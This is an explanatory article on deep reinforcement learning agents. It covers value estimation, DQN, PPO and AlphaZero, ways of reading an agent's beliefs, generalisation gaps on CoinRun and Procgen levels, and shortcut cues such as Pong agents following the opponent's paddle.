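# Generalisation failures and inconsistent beliefs in deep reinforcement learning agents

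## What is a deep reinforcement learning agent, and what counts as its beliefs?

Deep reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a neural network learns to act by trial and error. The network controls an agent, such as a chess program or a simulated robot, and training adjusts the network so that the agent collects more of a numerical reward, which measures how well it is doing. Since the mid-2010s, this method has produced agents that play Go, chess and several video games better than the best human players. But some of these agents fail when a small detail of the game changes, which is a failure of generalisation. Some also give judgements that cannot all be true, such as two different chances of winning from effectively the same position. These judgements are inconsistent beliefs, though the word "belief" needs careful definition here.

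### States, rewards and values

The terms state, action, reward and policy come from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning problems. The textbook *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) explains this model for board games. A state is a situation the agent can be in, such as a chess position, and an action is something the agent can do in that state. After each action, the agent receives a reward and the environment moves to a new state. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so the agent doesn't need a record of how it reached the current state. The policy is the rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state.

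Agents learn to maximise the return, which is the sum of all future rewards. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay, so with γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards.

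The Bellman equation ties these values together. For a policy π it reads

V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′)

where R is the reward, s′ runs over the possible next states and P is the probability of each. In words, the value of a state equals the reward for the action the policy takes there, plus the discounted average value of the states that may follow.

For example, an agent might walk along a corridor with three states, A, B and C. It gets no reward for moving from A to B and a reward of 10 for moving from B to C, where the episode ends. With γ = 0.9, C has a value of 0, B has a value of 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 10, and A has a value of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

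An agent that does not know the rewards in advance has to estimate these numbers from experience. Temporal difference learning does so by moving each estimate part of the way towards the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next state:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here α is the learning rate. Suppose all estimates start at 0 and α is 0.5. After one walk down the corridor, the estimate for B is 5, but the estimate for A is still 0 because B's estimate was 0 when the agent left A. After a second walk, the estimate for B is 7.5 and the estimate for A is 2.25. The agent has learned about A from its own unfinished estimate of B. This is called bootstrapping, and it can spread an error in one estimate to others.

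A table of values works for three states, but chess and video games have far too many states to list. Deep reinforcement learning therefore replaces the table with a neural network that computes the value or the policy from the state. The network produces an output for every state, including states the agent has never met. It uses the same weights for all states, so adjusting them for one state also changes the outputs for others.

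### Three ways of learning to act

The deep Q-network, or DQN, is a value-based agent. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained it on seven Atari games from screen images and rewards alone. The network takes the last four frames and gives one action value for each joystick action. The agent normally takes the action with the highest value, but sometimes acts at random to discover alternatives. It always acts at random at the start of training, and does so one time in ten after the first million frames. It stores its experiences in a memory and trains on random samples from them. For each sample, the training target is the reward plus γ times the highest action value in the next state, so DQN bootstraps. It has no separate policy, since it chooses actions directly from their estimated values. It is called model-free because it does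 not predict the next screen. DQN beat all earlier methods on six of the games and a human expert on three.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains an actor to assign probabilities to actions and a critic to estimate the value of each state. The actor plays for a fixed number of steps. The algorithm then calculates each action's advantage by adding the rewards that followed to the critic's estimate for the final state, and subtracting the critic's estimate for the state where the action began. Actions with a positive advantage become more probable, and those with a negative advantage become less probable. Large changes to the policy tend to ruin it, so PPO gives no further credit for improving an action's probability beyond a set ratio, typically 20 per cent in either direction. On seven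 simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, the average score was 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 without it. After training, the actor alone chooses the actions, so the agent can act sensibly in a state even if the critic's estimate of its value is badly wrong, and can act badly even if the estimate is accurate.

AlphaZero combines a network with tree search and learns by playing against itself (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). The network takes a board position and outputs move probabilities and an expected outcome, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. Before each move, the program simulates many lines of play in a growing search tree, favouring moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to high values so far, and that it has visited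 little. It then chooses a move according to visit counts, usually the most visited one. After each game, training moves the value estimate towards the actual result, without bootstrapping, and the move probabilities towards the visit counts. The search is selective. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, a leading conventional program, and lost none of their 100 games.

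### Levels and distribution shift

For years, researchers tested agents on exactly the game the agents had trained on. Such a test can't distinguish skill from memory, so newer tests use a family of levels, which are environments with the same rules but different details, such as the layout of a maze. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of Procgen, a suite of video games that generthe levels from numbers called seeds. The standard procedure is to train an agent on 200 fixed levels and then test it on the full range. The test is called zero-shot because the agent gets no further training on the new levels. The generalisation gap is the difference between the agent's average return on training levels and on held-out levels.

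Held-out levels can come from the same generator as the training levels, which gives new levels with the same overall mix, or they can come from a different source. The Distracting Control Suite, for instance, can change the colours of objects or the camera angle while keeping the task the same. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent met in training and those it meets in use. Because these shifts take many forms, Kirk and colleagues treat generalisation as a class of problems, and warn that a method that helps with one may worsen performance on another.

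### Four readings of "belief"

People explain behaviour by beliefs even when they don't know the inner workings behind it. For example, saying that a bear hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce helps to predict what the bear will do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, apply this idea to AI, taking it from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They define an AI's belief as a probabilistic statement derived from its internal model, such as that a certain decision has an 80 per cent chance of leading to a certain event. They don't claim that the machinery inside the system looks like such a model, and their definition implies nothing about consciousness. The practical difficulty is knowing where to look for beliefs. Researchers have looked in value estimates, the predictions of a learned model, the choices an agent makes,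 and maps of the future it expects.

**Value estimates** are the easiest to obtain, since DQN, a PPO critic and AlphaZero all compute them as numbers. They show how much reward the agent expects, but this is the reward used in training, which may differ from what an observer has in mind. Mnih and colleagues set every positive reward to 1 and every negative one to −1 during training, so their agent's values do not predict the game score. The same value can also represent different expectations. For example, an AlphaZero value of 0 could mean a certain draw or an even chance of winning and losing. Nor does a single value show when the agent expects rewards, so *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) modifies the estimator to predict each of the next N rewards separately.

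**The predictions of a learned model.** Some agents learn to predict the results of their actions. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, searches with a learned model in place of the rules of the game. This model need not be a picture of the world, because it is trained to predict only rewards, values and policies, never the next board or screen. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested how good these predictions are in *What model does MuZero learn?* They trained 30 agents on each of two simple control tasks and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, and compared the rewards that the model predicted for a course of action with those the environment gave. The model was generally too inaccurate to evaluate policies, and it got worse the more a policy differed from the one that had gathered the training data. MuZero's search leans towards moves that its policy network already favours, where the model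 is more accurate, and this limits the effect of the model's errors. A learned model can therefore show what the agent predicts along familiar paths, but its predictions about unfamiliar ones may be little more than noise that the agent seldom acts on.

**What choices imply.** DQN and PPO have no explicit model, but the term "world model" is loose enough that, according to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), even a policy can count as containing one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, give that thought a precise form. Their agent receives a goal and acts to achieve it. Give it a goal of the type "achieve X or achieve Y", and its first move reveals which of the two it is better placed to achieve. Enough such questions pin down the probability P of each transition in the environment. If the agent can handle goals with up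 to n steps, and fails at most a fraction δ more often than the best possible agent, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with a probability of one half and an agent that handles 51-step goals perfectly, the error bound is 0.1. The result does not hold for a myopic agent, which cares only about the immediate effect of its next action, so its choices contain no information about the probabilities. The original proof covers fully observed environments, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to partly observed ones.

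Richens and colleagues prove that the information is in the policy, but the agent need not use it to plan, and they decline to say what the agent "knows". They also recover the true behaviour of the environment, which a competent agent must have captured, rather than the agent's own view of it. Recovering the agent's view requires assuming that it acts nearly optimally according to its own model, an assumption that is least secure when the agent is failing.

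An agent's choices in one environment may also fail to reveal its beliefs about another. Bellot and colleagues imagine a medical AI that has learned exactly how two treatments affect blood pressure and a disease, and ask which it would prescribe to new patients whose blood pressure is held fixed by another drug. They construct two internal models that agree on everything the AI has observed. In one model, the first treatment scores an average of 0.2 for the new patients and the second scores 0.8. In the other, the averages are 0.8 and 0.4. Watching the AI treat its original patients therefore can't reveal which model it has, or which treatment it would choose for the new ones.

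**Maps of the expected future.** Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, wanted to know which outcome an agent intends when it acts. They first proved that action values cannot supply the answer. In their example an agent can go up or down at the first step, and each route ends in a best reward of 2. Both actions have the value 2, and that number does not reveal which route the agent expects to take. The remedy is to record the expected future during training. For every state and action the agent keeps a belief map H, which lists how often it expects to visit each state and action from there on, with later visits discounted. The update copies the rule for action values and puts a marker for "here, now" in place of the reward:

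H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [1(s, a) + γH(s′, a*) − H(s, a)]

where 1(s, a) is a map with a single 1 at the current state and action, and a* is the action with the highest value in the next state. In the corridor, the finished map for A holds 1 for A and 0.9 for B. Multiply each entry by its reward and add up, and the result is 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, the value of A. Yau and colleagues proved that this match holds at every stage of training when the agent stores its values in tables that start at zero.

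In their blackjack experiment, they compared a well-trained agent with one trained on a small, fixed set of stored games, in a hand where the player held 7 and the dealer showed 5. The belief maps showed that the poorly trained agent put too much weight on going bust if it took a card, which explained why it stopped drawing too early. A low action value would have shown that the agent was reluctant to draw, but not why. However, belief maps suit small problems, and the proof does not apply to deep networks, because their weights start at random. For DQN, a second network produces the map, and it can misrepresent what the first has learned.

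Yau and colleagues' proof concerns only what one can infer from values. A network contains more than its outputs, so their conclusion that no method could recover such expectations after training is too strong. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a trained agent for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes on to targets. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read the network's internal activity, to predict for each square whether the agent would later step on to it, from which side, and which way it would push a box off it. The probes did far better than equivalent ones that saw only the board. Because a probe could pick up information that the agent never uses, the researchers also altered the activity, and the agent formed and carried out different plans. Probes can find only the concepts that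 their designers thought to look for.

### Inconsistency and error

An agent's outputs are inconsistent when they break a relation that must hold whatever the truth is. In the corridor, the step from A to B always succeeds and gives no reward, so the value of A must be 0.9 times the value of B, regardless of what lies beyond B. An agent that values A at 9 and B at 20 is therefore inconsistent, and we can tell this without knowing the true value of B. The inconsistency alone does not show which value is wrong; here, the value of A is correct. Error is the distance between an output and the truth. An agent that values A at 18 and B at 20 satisfies the relation exactly, but both values are about double the true ones.

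This can happen to real agents. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) compares the Bellman error, which is the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation, with the value error, which is the difference between an estimate and the true value. If the Bellman error is zero for every state and action in the environment, the values are correct. But training data nearly always leave out some states and actions, and then infinitely many wrong value functions satisfy the equation on all the data. Errors in the same direction also mostly cancel between the two sides of the equation. With γ = 0.99, an agent that overrates everything by 1 has a Bellman error of only 0.01. An agent whose estimates are off by 1 at random, up or down, has an average Bellman error of 1, although its estimates are no less accurate. In the paper's experiments, minimising the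 Bellman error directly did reduce it, but produced less accurate values than a rival method.

The relation also has to connect outputs about the same quantity. A PPO critic estimates the return under the current policy, so its estimates for one state early and late in training can differ and both be correct. When the relation does apply, a violation proves that the agent is wrong somewhere, but passing the check is only weak evidence that it is right. Checking for inconsistency is therefore most useful in positions where the agent plays better than any human and nobody can supply the true value.

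## How much worse do agents do on levels they have not seen?

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that researchers still usually trained and tested agents in the same environment. It found that an agent's score could fall by a third on new levels, and that the size of the fall depended largely on how many levels the agent had trained on.

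### Why agents used to face only familiar levels

The custom of testing agents on the levels they trained on came from the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of dozens of Atari games that was long the standard test of deep reinforcement learning. The games differ widely, but within one game an agent meets nearly the same states again and again, so a memorised series of moves can score as well as real skill. Few other environments offered separate levels for testing.

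Researchers first tried to make memorising harder by adding sticky actions, which sometimes repeat the agent's previous move instead of the one it chose, or by starting episodes from random points. Experiments on generated mazes showed that agents often memorised their levels anyway. The custom of testing agents on their training levels also hid the problem, because it could not show a gap between performance on those levels and on new ones. This is presumably why reinforcement learning researchers seldom used regularisation, a group of techniques that stop a network from fitting its training data too closely, although it is routine elsewhere in machine learning.

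*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) showed that testing agents on the levels they trained on can be misleading. The researchers trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels in each of the 16 Procgen games, roughly as an Atari game presents them. An agent moved to the next level when it completed one, and the episode ended when it failed. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, though they rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers then chose levels at random, the scores were far lower, because the agents had learned almost nothing about how to play a level in general.

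A fair test needs many levels that the agent has not seen. One early benchmark divided the levels of the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog* into a training set and a test set, but there were so few levels that agents struggled to generalise and progress was hard to measure. Generating levels with a program removes this shortage. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) tried this with four simple games. Agents trained on generated levels of a fixed difficulty learned to play other generated levels in three of the games, though their scores were mediocre, and made no progress in the fourth. Their performance on levels designed by people depended strongly on the generator.

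### CoinRun and the number of training levels

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built the platform game CoinRun to measure generalisation. The player starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin that is always at the far right. This fixed position matters in later experiments, where researchers move the coin. Touching an obstacle or an enemy kills the player. The coin is the only reward, so the average score, on a scale from 0 to 100, is the percentage of levels that the agent solves.

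The researchers used PPO to train separate agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one more on an unlimited supply. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, regardless of how many levels it had. They then measured each agent's average score over 10,000 episodes on its training levels and on new levels from the same generator, with no further training. They repeated the experiment five times with new training sets, using both a small three-layer network from a later version of DQN and a deeper network.

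The generalisation gap is the average on the training levels minus the average on unseen levels. For the deeper network with 500 training levels, it is 99.16 − 80.25 = 18.91 points. The table gives the scores for a range of training sets, with gaps calculated from the unrounded figures.

| Training levels | Small network: training | Held-out | Gap | Deeper network: training | Held-out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
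| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 32.7 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 27.3 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 23.2 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 12.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 11.8 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 1.7 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 0.8 | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 |

When trained on 100 levels, both networks solve nearly all of those levels but only two-thirds of unseen ones. The deeper network almost closes this gap when trained on 4,000 levels, while the small one needs about 16,000. Between 100 and 16,000 training levels, the small network's gap shrinks by 31 points, but only 21 of those points come from a higher score on unseen levels. The other 10 come from a lower score on the training levels.

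In other games, agents need to train on far more levels before they do as well on new ones. In a maze game where the agent sees only the squares around it, an agent trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92 per cent of them and 68 per cent of new ones. With 16,000 training mazes, the figures were 99 and 87 per cent, and the gap closed only at about 128,000. In a harder version of CoinRun, with coins scattered over a larger level, agents trained on 100 levels scored 14.0 on those levels and 2.2 on new ones.

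Changes to the training method helped too. When agents trained on 500 CoinRun levels, standard regularisation narrowed the gap between training and unseen levels, as did covering random patches of the screen with coloured rectangles. Adding randomness to the agent's actions during training helped more than any of these. Combining several regularisation methods was only slightly better than using one, which suggests that they address much the same weakness.

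### Sixteen games instead of one

CoinRun is a single game, so its results might not hold elsewhere. Procgen extended the test to 16 games, including CoinRun, mazes, shooting games and other platform games. All use the same small colour screen and 15 actions, so one training program works for every game. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. The agents overfitted small sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training levels and unseen ones.

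In many games, once the training set passed a certain size, adding levels also improved the score on the training levels. This is unusual, since a network normally fits a large set of examples less closely than a small one. The researchers attribute the improvement to the easy levels in a varied set, which teach skills that the agent needs on hard ones. To test the opposite extreme, they trained agents on a single difficult level in each of eight games. After 200 million steps, the average return was 0 in all eight because the agents never came across a reward to learn from.

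Training on many different sets of levels takes a lot of computation, so "Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning" proposes a standard Procgen test with 500 training levels on the hard setting, or 200 on the easy one. The number 500 was chosen because agents are only just beginning to generalise at that size. A standard Procgen result therefore shows how well an agent generalises from a small sample of levels, and an agent that fails the test might still do well if trained on more.

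They rescale each return R to (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min) so that they can average over games with different scoring. R_max is roughly the best achievable return, and R_min is the return of an agent trained without seeing the screen. Even in this first set of results, some games had small gaps only because the agents did badly on both sets of levels.

### Changed physics

In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed the physics rather than the level. They trained PPO agents to control simulated robots under one setting of the physics, then tested them in 100 variants that scaled two properties, such as mass and friction, to between 0.1 and 3 times their normal values. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the average return across the variants was 622, compared with 1,260 for an agent trained on 26 settings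 of the physics. On a pole-balancing task, the corresponding returns were 527 and 907.

A robot with three times its normal weight may be unable to hop well under any policy, so the low scores alone don't prove a failure to generalise. On Hopper, however, the second agent's score shows that roughly twice the return was possible. A third agent reached 1,674 there without training on the variants. The researchers adjusted its reward during training according to its average score in 25 other variants. They also kept the best of 60 candidate policies at each round, so the improvement may come partly from selection.

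Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, argues that agents trained on varied environments often settle for behaviour that works well on average but is not the best in any particular environment, because they can't tell which environment they are in. In the paper's extreme example, action 1 earns the reward under one hidden setting and action 0 earns it under another, while the agent sees the same state in both. If the two settings are equally likely, no fixed policy can succeed more than half the time, however many examples it trains on. To do better, the agent needs to see the setting or work it out from what happens.

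### When the gap misleads

The gap between an agent's scores on training levels and unseen levels can be small or large for reasons that have little to do with generalisation. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) proposes comparing both scores with the return of a random policy, which picks each of the 15 actions with equal probability. Keshari trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each of eight Procgen games for 8 million steps, with six training runs per game. He tested the agent from each run for 384 episodes on the training levels and 384 on 100 held-out levels. The random policy played the same two sets of levels.

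The next table gives average returns on the held-out levels. A trained policy can sample, drawing each action at random according to the network's probabilities, or be greedy, always taking the most probable action. The gap in the last column is for sampled actions.

| Game | Random policy | Trained, sampled | Trained, greedy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 | −0.23 |
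| Fruitbot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 | 1.22 |
| Bigfish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 | 1.58 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 | 0.02 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.55 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Bossfight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 | 0.34 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 | 1.54 |

Miner and heist have almost the same gap, 1.55 and 1.54. In miner, where the player digs for diamonds, the sampled policy gets five times as much reward as random play on new levels, so it has learned something that applies to them. In heist, where the player collects keys to reach a locked gem, the trained policy is indistinguishable from random play on new levels. Each heist level gives a reward of either 10 or 0, so the trained policy completes about 29 per cent of new levels and the random policy about 32 per cent.

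An agent can have a small gap and still fail many levels. In CoinRun the gap is 0.02, but the agent solves only 57 per cent of levels, old or new, compared with 33 per cent for random play. In heist, the random policy earned 3.54 on the training levels and 3.15 on the held-out ones. That difference of 0.39 is within the margin of error and gives an idea of how large a gap can arise by chance.

The same miner network scores 5.93 when it samples its actions, but when it plays greedily, always taking the action it rates most likely, it scores 0.60, about half the score of random play. Greedy play was worse than random play in all six runs. Keshari suggests that when the network only slightly prefers one action, always taking that action can leave the agent stuck repeating a mistake, such as walking into a wall, whereas random moves would eventually free it.

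He also considered whether duplicate actions could explain the result. Several of the 15 actions do the same thing, so a network that puts most of its probability on going left might split it among three identical left moves, leaving a different action as the most probable one. To test this, he added up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing the most probable group. Greedy play still scored below random play in both miner and heist, which counts against this explanation. However, some actions are equivalent only in certain states, and the test did not merge those.

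Sampling does not always give higher scores. In fruitbot the greedy policy scored higher in all six runs, so no simple correction converts greedy scores into sampled ones or the reverse. The choice between greedy play and sampling also changes the gap. Under greedy play, heist has a gap of 0.71, but the two scores it comes from, 1.16 and 0.45, are both well below the random policy's scores.

Keshari also trained agents for longer on three of the games, running 25 million steps with 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16. The gap widened in all three. In starpilot it went from −0.23 to 2.11, even though the held-out return rose from 18.35 to 27.87, because the agent improved even more on the training levels. Ranking the two starpilot agents by their gaps would therefore put the weaker one first. In fruitbot the gap grew from 1.22 to 5.92 and the held-out return fell from 22.89 to 20.96,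 so the agent trained for longer generalised worse. In heist the training return rose from 4.42 to 6.94, but the held-out return of 3.00 was still no better than chance.

**Common practice.** Keshari examined the published code of twelve Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025. Eleven test agents on held-out levels, and all eleven sample actions when testing agents that learn a policy directly, as PPO does. In nine, the test code does not explicitly choose sampling but inherits it from a default or from the training code. Six also report a running average of test scores collected during training, which mixes several versions of the agent and so does not exactly describe any one of them. Keshari checked only the code, not the papers' numbers, and does not claim that any published result is wrong. All eleven projects treat training and held-out levels alike, so the gaps they report are fair comparisons,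 but these gaps may not be comparable with gaps measured elsewhere using greedy actions.

The main limit of his study is its small training budget. After 8 million steps, compared with the standard 25 million for easy Procgen levels, his agents had an average rescaled score of only 0.19 on held-out levels. The low number of parallel games may also have held them back. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026) found that PPO can stop improving because the experience it collects between updates becomes a poor guide to its true objective. With more than a million parallel environments, the agents in that study kept improving for a trillion steps. Better-trained agents usually favour some actions more strongly over others, so their sampled and greedy play could differ much less. The heist result does not depend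 on the short training, however, because it persisted at 25 million steps. In the original Procgen study, the held-out heist score on easy levels also ended close to random play, at about 2.

Random play is also a weak baseline. Keshari's dodgeball agent clearly beats it but does no better than the agent trained without seeing the screen. For bigfish and bossfight, results varied too much between runs to show a clear advantage over random play.

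### What is solved and what is not

Agents can master several of these games when levels are plentiful. The deeper CoinRun network solved 98 per cent of new levels with an unlimited supply, and the maze agent solved 99 per cent. Later agents learn a wider range of games. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) presented a new version of Dreamer, an agent that learns a model of its environment and uses the model's predictions to improve its policy. After 50 million steps on each Procgen game, its average rescaled score was 66 out of 100, against 43 for PPO and 65 for PPG, a method derived from PPO. Dreamer scored 9.9 out of 10 on CoinRun and 8.5 out of 10 on heist, so a deep reinforcement learning agent can learn to play heist. On bigfish it scored only 8.6 out of 40, where PPG scored 31.3. These results give a single score for each game, so they do not measure how much the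 agents lost on new levels.

Generalising from a few hundred levels is harder, but agents have improved at it. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023) describes an agent that explores during the test. It scored about 8.2 out of 10 on held-out mazes, so it solved roughly four in five.

Recent studies use different tests, so it is hard to name a best result from 2025 or 2026. *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains agents on 200 levels and tests them on the full range of easy levels, including those 200. *Impoola* (2025), which studies a change to the network, does the same. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) also trains on 200 levels but leaves them out of the test, which should hardly matter with so many levels to draw from. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*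 (2026) differs more, because it scores agents on the same 200 levels they trained on, with greedy play. It studies how critics affect learning, so it doesn't need new levels, but its scores are not evidence of generalisation.

All the Procgen tests draw their new levels from the generator that produced the training levels. Other kinds of change can reduce an agent's score to almost nothing. *VIGOR* (2026) tested agents on simulated robot-arm tasks after altering how the scene looked. Most of the existing methods scored close to zero under the two stronger grades of alteration. The paper's own method, which also learns a model of the environment, scored highest at every grade.

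## Why do agents fail at easier versions of games they have mastered?

New levels from a generator differ from the training levels in many ways at once, so a low score doesn't show which difference the agent could not handle. An intervention is more precise because it changes only one feature, such as an opponent's behaviour, in a game the agent plays well. The agent then plays the changed game without further training. If its score collapses, its play depended on that feature in some way. When the change should make the game easier, a collapse suggests that the agent relied on a shortcut, a cue that predicts reward in training but is not what the task is about.

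### Small changes to Amidar

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on Amidar, an Atari game similar to Pac-Man. The player moves along the lines of a grid and earns a reward the first time it covers each segment. Touching any of the five enemies ends the episode. Every game starts from the same position, and the enemies move on a fixed schedule.

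The researchers divided the game's states into three groups. On-policy states are those the trained agent meets in its usual play. Off-policy states are those it could reach by acting differently but normally doesn't. Unreachable states are valid positions that no series of moves from the start can produce, such as a board with a segment already filled in before the player has moved. Only unreachable states are certain to be new to the agent, so good play in the other two groups may come from memory, even in off-policy states, which the agent could have visited while exploring.

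Witty and colleagues rebuilt the game so they could edit it, and trained an improved version of DQN until its reward levelled off, after about 50 million actions. To put the agent in off-policy states, they let a person or another agent play the opening, or made the agent take 10 or 20 random actions. To create unreachable states, they made one small change before play began. They filled in up to four segments, added a segment, moved the player's starting place, shifted one enemy along its path, or removed up to four enemies.

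In one example, filling in a single segment cut the agent's reward by a factor of about ten, even though it left the agent closer to finishing the board. When the researchers filled in segments or moved the starting position, the agent mostly stood still and often lost without covering any segment. In the ordinary game, the errors in its value estimates were small and went in both directions, but in off-policy and unreachable states the estimates were consistently too high, especially where the agent played worst.

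Some changed boards might offer less reward, so the researchers also trained agents directly on each kind. The agent trained on boards with filled segments earned 77 per cent of the baseline reward, and the one trained with new starting positions earned 90 per cent, so much more reward was available in both conditions than the original agent collected. The agent trained with enemies removed earned only 14 per cent, even though fewer enemies should make the game easier. A low score in that condition is therefore weak evidence of what the original agent had learned.

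Starting each training game with 50 random actions made training more varied, and an agent trained this way earned almost twice as much reward as the original agent on all five kinds of changed board. Training for longer did not help, and agents whose training stopped before their reward levelled off did slightly better on the changed boards.

### The Pong shortcut

The Amidar experiments show that an agent can fail after a small change, but not what it had been relying on. Researchers did identify the cue that agents relied on in Pong. In this game, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and scores a point when the other player misses. The first to 21 points wins, so the final margin runs from −21 to 21. Trained agents often beat the built-in opponent 21–0.

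Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues discovered the shortcut while building agents whose decisions people can read (*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2024). These agents, called SCoBots, receive a list of the objects on the screen and calculate relations between them, such as distances. A decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests, then chooses the action. In Pong, the tree used the vertical distance between the two paddles to choose and made little use of the ball.

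This strategy works because the game's built-in opponent follows the height of the ball with a small delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, the researchers found a correlation of 0.996 between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. An agent that lines up its paddle with the opponent's therefore nearly always lines it up with the ball. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle the more reliable cue. As long as the opponent keeps following the ball, the agent earns much the same reward by using either cue, so training gives it little reason to prefer the ball.

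Two modified games separate the cues. In one, the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. In the other, a "lazy" opponent stops moving after it returns the ball. Neither change should trouble a player who watches the ball, and the lazy opponent is easier to beat. Against the invisible opponent, SCoBots and ordinary networks trained on screen images both fell to the level of random play. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) later reported in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* that their image-trained agents won the normal game by the full 21 points but lost to the lazy opponent by an average of 4.38.

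A SCoBot's decision tree shows which cue it uses. The evidence for the image-trained networks is indirect, because nobody can read their rule. The networks probably made some use of the ball too, since an agent that Blüml and colleagues trained on a list of object positions did much worse, losing every point to the lazy opponent.

Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent and other details that a Pong player doesn't need from the SCoBot's list, then retrained it. It scored 17.5 in the normal game, compared with 17.2 before, and could now also play against the invisible opponent, which supports the diagnosis that it had been relying on the opponent. In a separate experiment, they gave the agent an extra reward for keeping its paddle level with the ball, and it again learned to play without relying on the opponent.

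### Why importance maps did not reveal it

An importance map, also called a saliency map, highlights the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output. One way to make such a map is to blur a small patch of the image, measure how much the output changes, and repeat this across the screen. In Pong, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from an agent that follows the ball and aims it past the opponent, so researchers had no reason for suspicion. But an agent that mainly copies the opponent's paddle could produce much the same map, because the map doesn't show how the network uses the parts it highlights.

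Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, had already found that researchers relied too heavily on these maps. They counted 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 90 papers that used maps as evidence. Forty of these claims offered an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of their own by changing the state of the game and checking whether the map changed as expected.

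In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Agents often open a tunnel through the wall and send the ball behind it, where it destroys many bricks. Saliency maps highlight the tunnel, but this does not show that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels in general. When researchers shifted the wall sideways or mirrored it, the highlight did not simply move with the tunnel but grew stronger in some places and weaker in others, so it depended on location.

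In Amidar, the maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player. The researchers changed only this number, by freezing it, counting it down, resetting it at intervals or replacing it with random values. These changes affected the agent's reward, often because it died early, and random values and resets were clearly harmful. Yet the maps hardly changed. They correctly highlighted the score, but they did not show which changes to it would damage the agent's play.

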